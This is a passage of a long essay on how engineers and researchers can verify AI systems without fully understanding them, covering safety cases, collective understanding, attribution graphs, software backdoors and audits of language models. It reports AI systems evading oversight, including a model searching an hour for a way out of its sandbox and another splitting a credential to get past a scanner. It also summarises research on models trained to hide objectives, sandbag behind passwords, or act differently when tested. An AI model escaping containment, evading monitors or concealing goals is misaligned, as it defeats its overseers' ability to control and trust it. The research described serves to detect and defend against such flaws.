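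Chrome's sandbox also protects users without proofs about most of the browser. It limits the damage when other parts fail, much as seL4 limits a faulty program. The nearest counterpart for an AI model is a sandbox around it, which engineers can build from ordinary code and sometimes verify. But OpenAI's long-running model found a way out of its sandbox in an hour. Even a perfect sandbox wouldn't stop a model from giving bad advice or writing subtly faulty code, because developers intend its advice and code to leave the sandbox.

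### Safety cases

Someone eventually has to decide whether the tests, explanations and sandbox are enough together. In safety-critical industries, people set out the reasoning in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. A good safety case breaks the main claim into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each, so a critic can see what would follow if any piece of evidence were wrong.

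On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards its successes. The company called full safety cases "an aspirational north star". It acknowledged that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity.

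The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists many proposed safeguards. The table arranges them by the claim each kind of check would have to support.

| Check | Claim that rests on it | Examples from the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training and tests | The model will seldom attempt harm | Avoid rewarding cheating, track test recognition and block the run above a threshold |
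| Containment | An attempt will not reach the outside world | Have models from the current run attack the sandbox, then close the gaps |
| Monitoring | Somebody will notice an attempt in time | Alert a person on call and pause the run automatically |
| Records | Investigators can find out what happened | Store transcripts where nobody can alter them |

None of these safeguards requires anyone to explain the network's mechanisms. Monitoring comes closest to requiring this, because it relies partly on the reasoning a model writes before it acts. The guidelines would keep that reasoning hidden from automated graders so that the model does not learn to disguise it during training.

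OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of the model's alignment, and more on alignment and system-level controls once the model has wider access. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a developer would need separate arguments for later stages.

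Using several layers is sensible, but their combined strength is easy to overestimate. Suppose a model attempts something harmful in one run out of 100, the sandbox fails to stop one attempt in 100, and the monitor misses one in ten. Multiplying these gives one undetected escape in 100,000 runs, if the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli's objection applies more strongly here than to flight software, because a capable model may look for ways around several layers at once. In another incident that OpenAI described, a scanner blocked the long-running model from using a login credential. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them later, and openly said this was to get past the scanner. A model also trying to deceive its developers would probably not have mentioned it.

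Cotra (2026) thinks that talk of auditing safety cases is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written three days before OpenAI published its guidelines, she says that AI companies do not make structured claims about risk that outsiders could clearly verify or refute. Companies do report results on alignment benchmarks, but she finds it hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. OpenAI's proposal does more to address the lack of structured claims than the doubts about benchmarks, because a written argument lets outsiders see that a claim rests on test results but does not make those results more reliable.

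thezvi welcomed the guidelines as far better than existing practice, but did not think that following all of them would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced systems. He worries about relying on a list of risks, which protects only against the risks on it. He would also count any harmful attempt as an incident, even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up. By that standard, the long-running model's hour of searching for a gap in its sandbox would have been an incident even if it had found nothing.

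## Combining partial understanding across a group

A safety case combines the work of people who each know a different part of a system. One has tested the sandbox, another has studied the monitor, a third has traced a few circuits, and perhaps none of them could defend the whole argument. The group as a whole may understand the system, or its members may only understand separate pieces of it. Philosophers have tried to define this difference, and engineers encounter it whenever something breaks that no single person can explain.

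### Whether a group can understand what no member does

*Group Understanding* (Boyd, 2021) says that a person who understands why something is so must have the fact and the reasons for it in mind, have them right, and grasp how the reasons support the fact. Philosophers disagree about what grasping is, but someone who grasps this connection can usually do things like explain it in their own words or draw the right conclusion about a similar case.

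Boyd then compares two accounts of group understanding. On the deflationary account, a group understands something when all or most of its members do. On the inflationary account, a group's understanding doesn't depend solely on whether its members understand. The deflationary account would imply that the developers of Linux, as a group, do not understand the kernel, since hardly any of them knows more than part of it.

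Boyd also objects to the deflationary account by imagining two historians, Celine and Tamika, who each partly understand why Rome fell. Celine blames the barbarian invasions and Tamika blames corruption. In his example, both causes were real and either would have been enough, but each historian rejects the other's explanation. Anyone who asked the pair why Rome fell would therefore come away confused, despite what each of them understands.

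Counting votes doesn't reliably solve the problem. Suppose three engineers are investigating an outage, in an example adapted from one of Boyd's.

| Engineer | A full disk contributed | A late alarm contributed | Both contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | No | Yes | No |
| Cho | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The group accepts both causes if it votes on each separately, but rejects the complete explanation if it votes on that instead. Both procedures look reasonable, so the members' opinions alone do not determine what the group thinks.

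The inflationary account avoids these difficulties but faces what Boyd calls the problem of distributed grasping. It is hard to see how a group could grasp a connection that no member grasps. Boyd compares this to four friends who pull a man out of a river with a rope that none of them could have held alone. They grasp the rope together because each depends on the others. Boyd proposes that a group similarly grasps an explanation when the explanation is represented somewhere in the group and the members rely on one another to reach it. The members must recognise that they are contributing to a common goal they could not achieve alone.

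Boyd illustrates this with two car repair shops whose specialists are equally skilled. At one shop, the mechanics for engines, brakes and alignment work in sequence and trust each other. At the other, they work in isolation and keep redoing each other's checks. If a car comes in with a noise caused by its brakes and alignment together, both shops might get rid of the noise, but Boyd thinks only the first could tell the owner what had caused it. In large organisations, he allows that people can rely on each other indirectly, through subgroups. A developer of sound drivers may depend on her own team, while that team depends on the people who look after memory.

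Boyd argues that nobody at the good repair shop understands the whole car. If that understanding exists at all, only the group can have it. This is Boyd's reply to a possible objection that groups only produce understanding and individuals possess it, as when several experts advise one person who ends up understanding the matter.

Boyd seems to overstate the importance of trust. Software teams constantly check each other's work, and this usually improves it. The first shop can explain the noise because the brake and alignment mechanics talk to each other, but two mechanics could rely on each other completely without ever talking.

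Delarivière (2020), in *Collective Understanding*, defines understanding as having enough of the relevant abilities. He argues that whether a group has those abilities depends on whether people can predict or explain its behaviour by treating it as a single agent with beliefs, aims and methods. He contrasts two groups that do equally well in an exam. In the Composite Class, randomly chosen people each add their own answers, and the result is too fragmented to look like one person's work. On the Expert Planet, every inhabitant plays the part of one neuron in an expert's brain. The planet fills in the exam as the expert would, so if any group can understand the subject, this one does.

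Delarivière adds a middle case, a class that gives whatever answers most members agree on. Its answers are coherent, but statements about the class are only shorthand for statements about its members. He thinks a group deserves credit of its own when its beliefs can't be straightforwardly translated into those of its members. He does not say whether any real group qualifies. A company that wants to check its engineers' work benefits when the translation is easy, because it can trace a wrong answer to the person who gave it.

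*Understanding phenomena* (Malfatti, 2022) holds that one understands something only if one can follow, and reasonably endorses, a suitable theory, map or model of it. Malfatti describes science teachers who privately deny that people are changing the climate. For a school event, they study the scientific reports and commit themselves as a group to the accepted theory, which they can explain and apply to new questions. She argues that the group endorses the theory and so understands climate change, though no member does.

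The example shows that a group's official position can be better than its members' opinions. It is less relevant to an operating system, because every teacher already knows the whole theory without believing it, whereas kernel developers believe what they know but each knows only part of the system.

In *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* (2015), Ludwig argues that what a group achieves does not show that the group has a mind. Several people can lift a piano that none could lift alone, and this requires no "super-agent with huge biceps and thighs", only that each of them contributes to lifting it. He argues that the same is true of a group that assembles a radio when no member remembers all the steps. The members' memories, skills and prompts to each other fully explain the result, so a group mind would add nothing to the explanation. If no member has the whole solution in mind,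 it is spread among them, as the design of a house can be spread across separate blueprints for each floor.

Ludwig's objection does not weaken the practical case for collective understanding, because he accepts that groups can do what their members cannot do alone. His blueprint example also suggests where such groups go wrong. If the stairs on one drawing do not meet the landing on the next, there is no group mind to notice the mismatch, so someone has to compare the two drawings.

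Saying that "the scientific community understands" something may be similarly loose. Khalifa and Goldberg, in *Do Scientific Communities Understand?* (2025), propose treating such statements as useful fictions. On their account, we can appropriately say that a community understands something if at least one member understands it, partly because of the community's social environment, and has communicated that understanding according to the community's norms. They accept that astronomers "understood" planetary orbits in 1543, when Copernicus published his theory, although most of his colleagues rejected it.

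Khalifa and Goldberg's main example is a single paragraph in a review of research on hunger and aggression. The paragraph draws on 12 publications with 67 co-authors between them, yet one reader can come to understand the phenomenon from it. Khalifa and Goldberg limit their claim to whole disciplines and take no position on laboratories. If the claim were extended to AI companies, a company would count as understanding why its model gave a certain answer once one researcher had worked it out and published it. The company would not count as understanding the whole model until one person understood all of it. By the same standard, Linux developers as a group would not count as understanding the whole of Linux, because no single developer does.

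A company can decide whether to rely on a team without settling whether groups have minds. For that decision, the philosophers' examples are useful because they show what a group needs besides correct fragments. The fragments must cover everything that bears on the question, and members must know whom to ask about each. Members must also be able to resolve contradictions, which Celine and Tamika could not do, and somebody must examine how the fragments fit together. Finally, the group should be able to answer new questions in a way that people can check against the system itself. Some experimental evidence supports the value of knowing whom to ask. Ludwig describes evidence that people who learn a task together perform it better than people who trained separately for its parts.

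### A navigation team and a website

*Cognition in the Wild* (1995), by the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, contains the best-known description of such a group, the navigation team of a US Navy ship he called the *Palau*. Near land, the team worked out the ship's position every few minutes. Sailors on either side of the bridge sighted landmarks and reported their bearings, a recorder wrote these down, and a plotter drew each one as a line on the chart. Two lines are enough to give a position, but the team used three. If the bearings were right, the lines nearly met at a point. A large triangle meant that something was wrong, so the plotter could detect a mistake about a landmark he had never seen.

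During one approach to harbour, the ship lost power and then the use of its gyrocompass, which had supplied bearings relative to true north. The team had to calculate them instead:

true bearing = relative bearing + compass heading + deviation + variation

Deviation corrects for the ship's magnetism, and variation for the difference between magnetic and true north. Suppose a landmark is 40 degrees to the right of the bow, the compass reads 345, the deviation is 1 and the variation is 14. The total is 400, and subtracting a full circle of 360 leaves a true bearing of 40. At first, the sailors ordered and divided the additions differently each time. After about thirty bearings, they had settled into a stable division of the arithmetic that nobody had planned. Hutchins concluded that the team had discovered the solution before any of its members had. Ludwig would probably disagree. In a number-guessing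 game he discusses, groups improved as their members drifted into different roles, and he thinks this shows only that each player learned how to contribute.

Software engineers have a harder job than the *Palau*'s crew because they can't directly see the system they are operating. The *STELLA* report (2017) came out of a workshop where engineers from Etsy, IBM and the stock exchange IEX discussed outages with researchers from Ohio State University. It points out that engineers see only screens, logs and the results of commands, and infer the rest. Each engineer's mental model of the system is incomplete, differs from those of colleagues and may be out of date. The report argues that the accuracy of any one person's model falls rapidly as the system becomes more complex.

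In an outage, engineers combine these models. Someone notices an odd reading, a colleague says what should have produced it, and a third person knows of a recent change that would explain the difference. They test that explanation on the system and revise their models if it fails. They often learn this way that a part does not work as they had thought. But bringing in another expert means briefing her while the system is still failing, and the people who know enough to do it are usually the busiest.

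GitHub published a detailed account of an outage in which the main parts worked as its engineers had configured them. On 21 October 2018, maintenance on optical equipment cut the connection between GitHub's East Coast network hub and its main East Coast data centre for 43 seconds. The databases were managed by a program called Orchestrator, which ran as copies in several places and could act when a majority agreed.

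| Part | What it was supposed to do | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Choose new main databases if the old ones became unreachable | Chose databases on the West Coast |
| East Coast databases | Accept changes and copy them to the West Coast | Accepted a few seconds of changes that they could not copy |
| West Coast databases | Accept changes once they became the main ones | Accepted the changes that came next |
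| Applications | Send changes to the current main databases | Sent them across the country |

When the connection returned, the databases on each coast had changes that the other lacked, so the engineers could not switch back without losing some. Many applications still ran on the East Coast and could not cope with the delay in reaching databases on the West Coast. For example, if a page makes 50 database requests one after another and each round trip takes 60 milliseconds, the reader waits an extra three seconds. GitHub chose to preserve users' data even though recovery would take longer. Restoring the databases from backups and synchronizing them took many hours, and the service was degraded for just over 24 hours.

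In its analysis, GitHub found that Orchestrator had behaved as configured, but the applications could not support the arrangement it created. One engineer could have described Orchestrator accurately, and another the applications, without either predicting the outage. To predict it, one of them would have had to ask how the applications would perform if the main databases moved across the country. Once GitHub's staff had put the two accounts together, they planned a simple remedy, which was to stop Orchestrator from moving the main databases between regions.

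Ludwig discusses a puzzle in which local knowledge is enough. Each person in a network chooses a colour, and the group succeeds when no two neighbours have the same one. Groups found solutions faster when members could see only their immediate neighbours. But in that puzzle, the whole network must be right if every pair of neighbours is right, which was not true of GitHub's databases and applications.

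### How attribution graphs combine features

Before researchers can combine their accounts of a neural network's parts, they have to work out how those parts interact. *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which Anthropic published in March 2025, describe a method for working this out one prompt at a time. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features contributed to an answer and how strongly each influenced the others.

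The researchers begin by training a cross-layer transcoder, a larger version of the transcoders that imitate single layers. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. They replace the blocks of neurons that process each token with this transcoder and keep the attention layers. The resulting "replacement model" has parts that are easier to interpret than the original neurons. But for a small model with 18 layers, the best replacement chose the same most likely next token as the original only about half the time.

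To study a particular prompt, researchers correct the replacement model so that it gives exactly the same output as the original model for that prompt. They run the original model and record its attention patterns, which show how much information each token took from the others, then hold these patterns fixed in the replacement. They also add an error term at each layer for each token, equal to whatever the features failed to reproduce.

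The nodes of the graph are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the likely next tokens and the error terms. With the attention patterns and a few other quantities fixed, the influences on a node add up. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 3 units from features for Texas, 2 from features for naming a capital and 1 from an error term. Then a sixth of its input is unexplained. People cannot interpret error terms, and the graph does not show what caused them.

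A complete graph would be far too large to read, so the researchers prune it by working back from the answer and keeping the nodes with the most influence. Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the behaviour the graph explained. People then group features with similar meanings and label the groups. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The graph also shows a more direct path from Dallas to Austin.

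The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers test it by intervening on the original model. In the Dallas example, they replaced the activity of the Texas features with the activity of California features from another prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used an intermediate step, because the researchers predicted the new answer from the explanation before they intervened.

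Anthropic's researchers said that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published were among the successes. Understanding a graph took a person a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. Later in 2025, they extended the method to explain part of how the model's attention patterns are computed, which they had treated as fixed in the first graphs. The systems that began to automate circuit explanations in 2026 should save many of those hours, but they won't help much with prompts where the important steps are hidden in the error terms.

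### From single prompts to a general account

A graph explains one answer, and a collection of graphs does not yet explain the model. The features for Texas may affect the answer to a question about Dallas but not one about Houston, where the model might take the direct path. A graph also omits inactive features, although a model may have not refused a request because something kept a refusal feature switched off. The graph's attention patterns are also specific to one prompt, so the connections that depend on them can change when someone rewords the question.

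Researchers can calculate some connections between features directly from the weights, without choosing a prompt. But superposition also creates connections between many pairs of features that are never active together, and these connections have no effect in practice. To tell which connections matter, researchers need to know which features are active together on real text, so they still need examples. VPD, which divides up a network's parameters, is meant to avoid this problem, but researchers have tried it only on a small model.

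Some parts of a model are reused across prompts. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers found features that add numbers by their last digits, such as a number ending in 6 and one ending in 9. Such features were active both in ordinary sums and when the model had to work out the year of a journal's volume from the year the journal began. A researcher who had studied the sums could have told a colleague working on citations what these features did. If much of a model consists of such reusable parts, each new explanation should take less work as more parts are explained.

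Combining explanations also combines their mistakes. Suppose an account of a model's behaviour has 20 steps, each with an independent 95% chance of being right. The chance that every step is right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, this rises to about 82%. To be 95% sure of the whole account, researchers would need each step to be right about 99.7% of the time, which is far beyond what anyone has shown for feature labels.

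The result depends a good deal on the assumption that steps fail independently. If every step failed on the same difficult 5% of cases, all 20 would be right on the other 95%. If each step failed on a different 5%, some step would be wrong in every case. Shared weaknesses would therefore help a chain of explanations, although they make backup systems less reliable than engineers expect.

Checks at the handovers can help more than small improvements in the average. If a colleague catches four out of five mistakes before the next step, the error rate falls from 5% to 1%, and the chance that the whole account is right rises from 36% to 82%. The *Palau*'s plotter used his triangle of lines as such a check. Interventions serve a similar purpose for attribution graphs, because a wrong link should produce a wrong prediction about the answer. They work less well when two mistakes cancel, or when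 the test prompts do not exercise the faulty link.

### The case for coordinated discovery

Most research on explaining AI does not attempt to build a general account. *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Kästner and Crook, describes the usual approach as "divide and conquer", meaning that researchers develop many separate methods and match each to a particular user and situation, not that they divide a network into modules. One popular method, LIME, fits a simple formula around a single decision to show which parts of the input counted most. Another identifies what would have to change for a person to get a different decision, such as a higher income on a loan application.

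Kästner and Crook accept that these methods are useful but argue that no number of such results would explain how the system works. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a label saying "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label shows which part of the image caused the mistake, but not why the label outweighed the fruit. Researchers who studied the network's internals found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explains the mistake and makes similar ones predictable.

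Kästner and Crook recommend that researchers work more like biologists, sharing concepts and tools and supporting each claim with several kinds of evidence. Researchers break a behaviour into simpler functions, look for the parts that perform them, intervene on those parts and try to put the system back together. Their main example is the work of Olah and his colleagues on InceptionV1, an image classifier. Olah's group sorted the neurons in the model's first five convolutional layers into families and traced a circuit of about 50,000 parameters that detects curves. Early neurons detect simple edges, later neurons combine these into lines and slight curves, and still later neurons combine those into full curves.

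Olah's group then ran tests that could have proved the account wrong. They used artificial images with different colours and fillings to check whether the neurons responded to curves in general or only to certain curved objects. One member also followed the explanation to set the weights of a new curve detector by hand, and it responded to images much as the original did. This second test resembles asking a programmer to rewrite a module from its documentation alone. If the new module works, the documentation probably contains most of what matters.

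Kästner and Crook admit that this research takes far more time and money than applying a ready-made method, and may be worthwhile only where the stakes are high. They answer the worry that researchers could never keep up with new models by arguing that findings may transfer between models. Olah's group found curve detectors in several image classifiers, which is some evidence for this. Kästner and Crook also suggest that slow research could be an advantage, because if governments required some mechanistic explanation before companies deployed a system, politicians and the public would have time to respond.

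They are right that separate results need a common plan, but their example falls well short of a whole system. Curve detection is one function in the early layers of an image classifier, where researchers could easily see what the parts were for. DeepMind's researchers found components for a single task in the much larger Chinchilla, but those components did worse when the format changed slightly. Coordination lets researchers combine results like these, but it can't make up for results that hold only under the original conditions.

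Kästner and Crook also mention that ordinary people often trust a technology because they believe that someone understands it deeply. For an operating system, that understanding is usually spread across a group. The belief is reasonable if the group's members can find each other and solve problems that cross their specialities, as GitHub's engineers eventually did. For a language model, the public would currently be trusting people who can explain a few mechanisms well but have no overview of the rest.

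### Joint work between laboratories

Interpretability researchers have begun to build the shared infrastructure that such coordination needs. In 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models. Neuronpedia, a public website, lets people look up features from this and other collections, see the texts that activate them, read or propose labels, and test what happens when they strengthen a feature. Researchers can refer to the same feature by its number, much as kernel developers can refer to the same line of code. But each number applies only to one autoencoder for one model, so a laboratory that trains its own autoencoder can't use these numbers to identify its features.

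Attribution graphs have also spread beyond Anthropic, which developed them. In May 2025, Anthropic helped release an open-source program for producing them, and Neuronpedia added a page where people can make, label and share graphs for small open models. In August, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode, which runs Neuronpedia, published a review of the method that included replications and comparisons of different kinds of transcoder. Researchers found that Gemma 2, which another company had trained on other data, uses two-step reasoning like that in the Dallas example. This is better evidence for the method than a second success at Anthropic would have been, because the new team could not rely on the first team's model, dictionary or unwritten habits.

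Replication is much harder for the models that matter most. Outsiders can repeat the Gemma experiments because they have the weights, but cannot repeat Anthropic's experiments on Claude or examine the three-quarters of prompts on which its graphs gave little insight. Companies have commercial and security reasons to keep their weights private, but they could give a few outside researchers supervised access, or agree to trace the same prompts on their own models and publish failures as well as successes. Either step would show other laboratories which findings they could safely build on.

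## Finding hidden flaws without understanding the whole

Anthropic's graphs gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts its researchers tried, so anyone looking for a dangerous flaw in a language model has to search with most of the model unexplained. Engineers looking for security holes in a large program also understand only part of it, and they often succeed. How much a partial understanding helps depends on whether the flaw is accidental or someone has hidden it.

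### A plain mistake and a planted backdoor

OpenSSL is a free library that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. A feature added in 2012 let a browser check that a connection was still open by sending the server a short message and its length. The server then sent the message back. The programmer who wrote it forgot to compare the stated length with the real one. Someone could send four characters, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive those four followed by whatever came next in the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys. The error, known as Heartbleed, stayed in released versions for about two years.

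A small group of mostly unpaid developers maintained OpenSSL. One of them reviewed the new feature and missed the error. Tests using messages that stated their true length passed because the server answered them correctly, and tools that scanned code for common mistakes also missed the error. In 2014, a Google engineer found it by reviewing the code, and engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently while improving a testing tool. Neither discovery required understanding the whole library. Anyone who read the right few lines and knew that a program should not trust a length supplied by a stranger had a good chance of seeing the problem.

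XZ Utils, which compresses files on most Linux systems, had one unpaid maintainer, Lasse Collin, so its truck factor was about 1. Starting in 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent him useful changes, while other accounts, probably fake, complained that he was slow and said he should share control. Tan became a co-maintainer and in early 2024 released two versions containing a backdoor. On some systems, the remote login program loads the XZ library, and the backdoor would have let anyone with the right secret key run commands on those systems.

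Tan was an owner, so review by an owner was no protection. Tan hid the malicious code in files that looked like test data. Part of the script that unpacked it was in the release package but not in the public repository, where other people read changes. Tan had also got an automated testing service to turn off a feature that might have exposed the backdoor. Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor in March 2024 because remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long. He did not maintain XZ Utils and had been measuring something else. Linux distributions withdrew the new versions before most users had installed them.

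Adding readers is a sensible way to catch errors like Heartbleed, because the error stays in place and each competent reader has some chance of noticing it. Extra readers help less against someone like Tan, who could see which places other people checked and hide code elsewhere. But hidden code still has to run, and running it can have side effects. Freund knew little about the component at fault, but he knew how long a login should take, and a slow one was enough to make him investigate. His success is only mildly reassuring, because nobody can tell how many backdoors cause no delay and go unnoticed.

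A neural network can have accidental or planted flaws too. The image model that recognised fish by anglers' fingers had an accidental one, and an employee or outsider could plant one by slipping examples into the training data. Training might also produce a flaw that the model conceals, which has no close counterpart in OpenSSL or XZ Utils. Some models behave differently when they recognise a test, whereas inspecting code doesn't make a missing length check any harder to see.

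### Parts that nobody can inspect

In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a flaw that nobody could find by reading source code. The flaw is in the compiler, the program that translates source code into a binary. Suppose an attacker alters a compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it translates the login program. Anyone who reads the compiler's source will see this alteration, so the attacker adds a second one, which makes the compiler insert both alterations whenever it translates its own source. He compiles this version once and then deletes both alterations from the source. The compiler's binary still contains them, and so will every new compiler that people build with it from the clean source.

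Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Taken literally, this would rule out trusting almost any computer, since nobody creates the compiler, the operating system and the processor alone. David A. Wheeler gave a less drastic answer by showing how an engineer can test a suspect compiler with an unrelated one, without reading either binary. The engineer uses the unrelated compiler to translate the suspect compiler's clean source, then uses the result to translate the same source again. If the suspect binary was built faithfully from that source, the second result should be identical to it. The test works only if compiling the same source always gives the same result and the unrelated compiler does not contain the same trick.

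Developers of neural networks can't use this test, because they have no clean source for a model. The training data and the training program come closest, but a second run with a different random seed gives different weights, so a mismatch wouldn't be evidence of tampering. Companies also use existing models to write code, produce training text and grade the answers of new models, so a flaw in an old model can enter a new one in several ways. A model trained on another's output can pick up the other's traits even when the output, such as a list of numbers, seems unrelated to them. This effect, called subliminal learning, happens mainly when both models start from the same base. A person who read the numbers would find nothing wrong with them, just like someone reading the source code in Thompson's attack.

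### Four teams and a hidden objective

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a flaw into a language model and asked other people to find it. The model's objective was to get high scores from reward models, which grade answers automatically during training, by exploiting their supposed errors.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) describes the stages of this training. The model first learned from synthetic documents that reward models had 52 biases, such as favoring chocolate in recipes and answers that recommend films. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then taught it to exploit most of these biases and to hide this. The model also exploited the few biases that were left out of this later training, so it had learned something more general than the specific behaviors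 it was trained on.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing how Marks and colleagues had trained it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all uncovered the objective within the game's time limit. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to expose the objective, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not uncover the objective.

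This is good evidence that people can find a concealed flaw in a model they mostly do not understand. It is weaker evidence that they need access to the model's internals, because only one team worked without that access and the other three had the data as well. In later tests, Marks and colleagues had the model continue a passage that described an assistant's strange behaviour in the third person. The biases came up in 11.4% of samples. At that rate, 20 samples would have had about a 91% chance of including at least one mention, although an auditor would still have had to recognise its importance.

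The replication used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and trained it to hide its objective more effectively. After the last stage of training, third-person passages almost never exposed the objective. Sheshadri and colleagues then examined the 20 features most active at the start of the model's replies. One was active when the model added an unnecessary decimal place, recommended a film or exploited several other biases. It was also active when the model read the documents describing those biases. Before the training, the same feature had responded mainly to technical text, including chemistry. The researchers knew what they were looking for, and say they can't tell whether the feature would have led a blind auditor to the answer.

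Agents can also play the game. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that one agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools found Marks's objective in 13% of attempts. The agent tended to fixate on its early ideas. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

### Benchmarks for auditors

One hidden objective is too small a sample for comparing methods. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or cheating on programming problems by writing the expected test results into the code. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or through documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not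 to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses the model's internals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Many passages for the model to continue | No | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the model write as the user | No | 53.2% |
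| Many forced openings to the model's replies | No | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | No | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

In the three most successful set-ups, a second model wrote varied prompts for the agent. Tools that use a model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and less thoroughly taught to conceal. The same tools lowered the rate by three or four percentage points on models taught to conceal more thoroughly.

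Some of these failures came from how the agent used its evidence. When it investigated a model that cheated on programming problems, a sparse autoencoder showed it features for the input and output formats of competitive programming. This was a strong hint, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. In other cases, steering the model towards honesty made it confess to faults it did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. A stronger agent might do better with the same tools. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that careful preparation of the tools may matter less as agents improve.

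*Pando* (2026) compares methods on 720 models that make decisions by rules planted in training. When the models explained their decisions faithfully, asking them worked at least as well as every method that used their internals. But an auditor worried about concealment can't assume that the explanations are faithful.

Every model in AuditBench has a planted flaw, so the benchmark can't test whether an agent would wrongly report one in a model that has none. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a harder game that included models with and without planted flaws. Sandbagging means concealing a capability, for example by doing badly on a test for dangerous skills. A red team prepared five models, two of which did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The team gave the other three odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse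 the auditors.

The auditors had 160 person-hours to study transcripts, try different prompts and read the models' activations. They wrongly labelled three models as sandbaggers and missed one of the two real ones, so they classified one of the five models correctly. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they got two right. Random guessing would have got 2.5 right on average. The activation-reading detectors detected one of the sandbaggers across many tests, but they also responded to the odd habits, and the auditors could not tell which readings to trust.

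Five models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate how often such audits fail. But the result shows that AuditBench's percentages would be a misleading guide to real audits, where nobody knows beforehand whether there is anything to find.

### Internal analysis in system cards

Developers report their own audits in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. According to the replication of Marks's game, methods from the game have informed audits of models that Anthropic later released.

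When Anthropic's researchers audited Claude Sonnet 4.5, they found that it misbehaved somewhat more often if they suppressed its recognition of tests. Barez and colleagues explain that the researchers suppressed this recognition with a steering vector, a list of numbers that they combined with the model's activations. A tester who could see only the model's answers, and not its internals, would have struggled to correct the ordinary test results in this way.

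The researchers did not need to explain how the model recognised tests, but without that explanation they could not be sure that the vector had removed all of its recognition, so the corrected rate might still have been too low. Barez and colleagues also report that researchers identified features associated with broad misbehaviour after narrow training on bad examples. These features sometimes revealed the problem before behavioural tests did. In both cases, the researchers looked for signs of a particular problem, which is closer to Freund's investigation of a slow login than to an inspection of the whole system.

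### What planted flaws say about natural ones

Software engineers have also planted faults to measure how well testers find them. In the early 1970s, Harlan Mills of IBM proposed using the results to estimate how many real faults remained. Suppose a manager secretly adds 20 faults to a program, and testers find 15 of them along with 30 real ones. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the testers have found three-quarters of each, so the program had about 40 real faults and 10 remain. If real faults are only half as easy to find, the same results mean the program had about 80 and 50 remain.

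Audits of neural networks depend on the same assumption, which researchers have good reasons to doubt. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planting a behaviour through narrow training may change only a small, readable part of a model, whereas a natural flaw might be more diffuse and harder to find. Taylor and colleagues point out that planted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones. Their red team trained models to do badly without any visible reasoning, while a model that sandbagged for its own reasons might write those reasons down and so be easier to detect.

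How a behaviour is planted in a model can greatly affect how easy it is to detect, even when the behaviour is equally strong. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) trained small models to believe false facts about baking cakes, to prefer Italian food, or to bring up submarines in conversations about military matters. It planted each behaviour using seven training methods, adjusted so that the models showed it about equally often, and then tried to detect it from the models' internals using prompts on unrelated subjects. Detection varied widely, and no training method consistently made the behaviour easiest to detect.

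In one of the seven methods, the researchers planted the habit in a more natural way, by modifying some of the data in a model's ordinary training rather than adding special training at the end. These models were often harder to interpret than the others, though models that learned a habit by copying another model's answers were generally harder still. If natural flaws resemble these, success on the usual planted flaws may greatly overstate how well audits would find natural ones.

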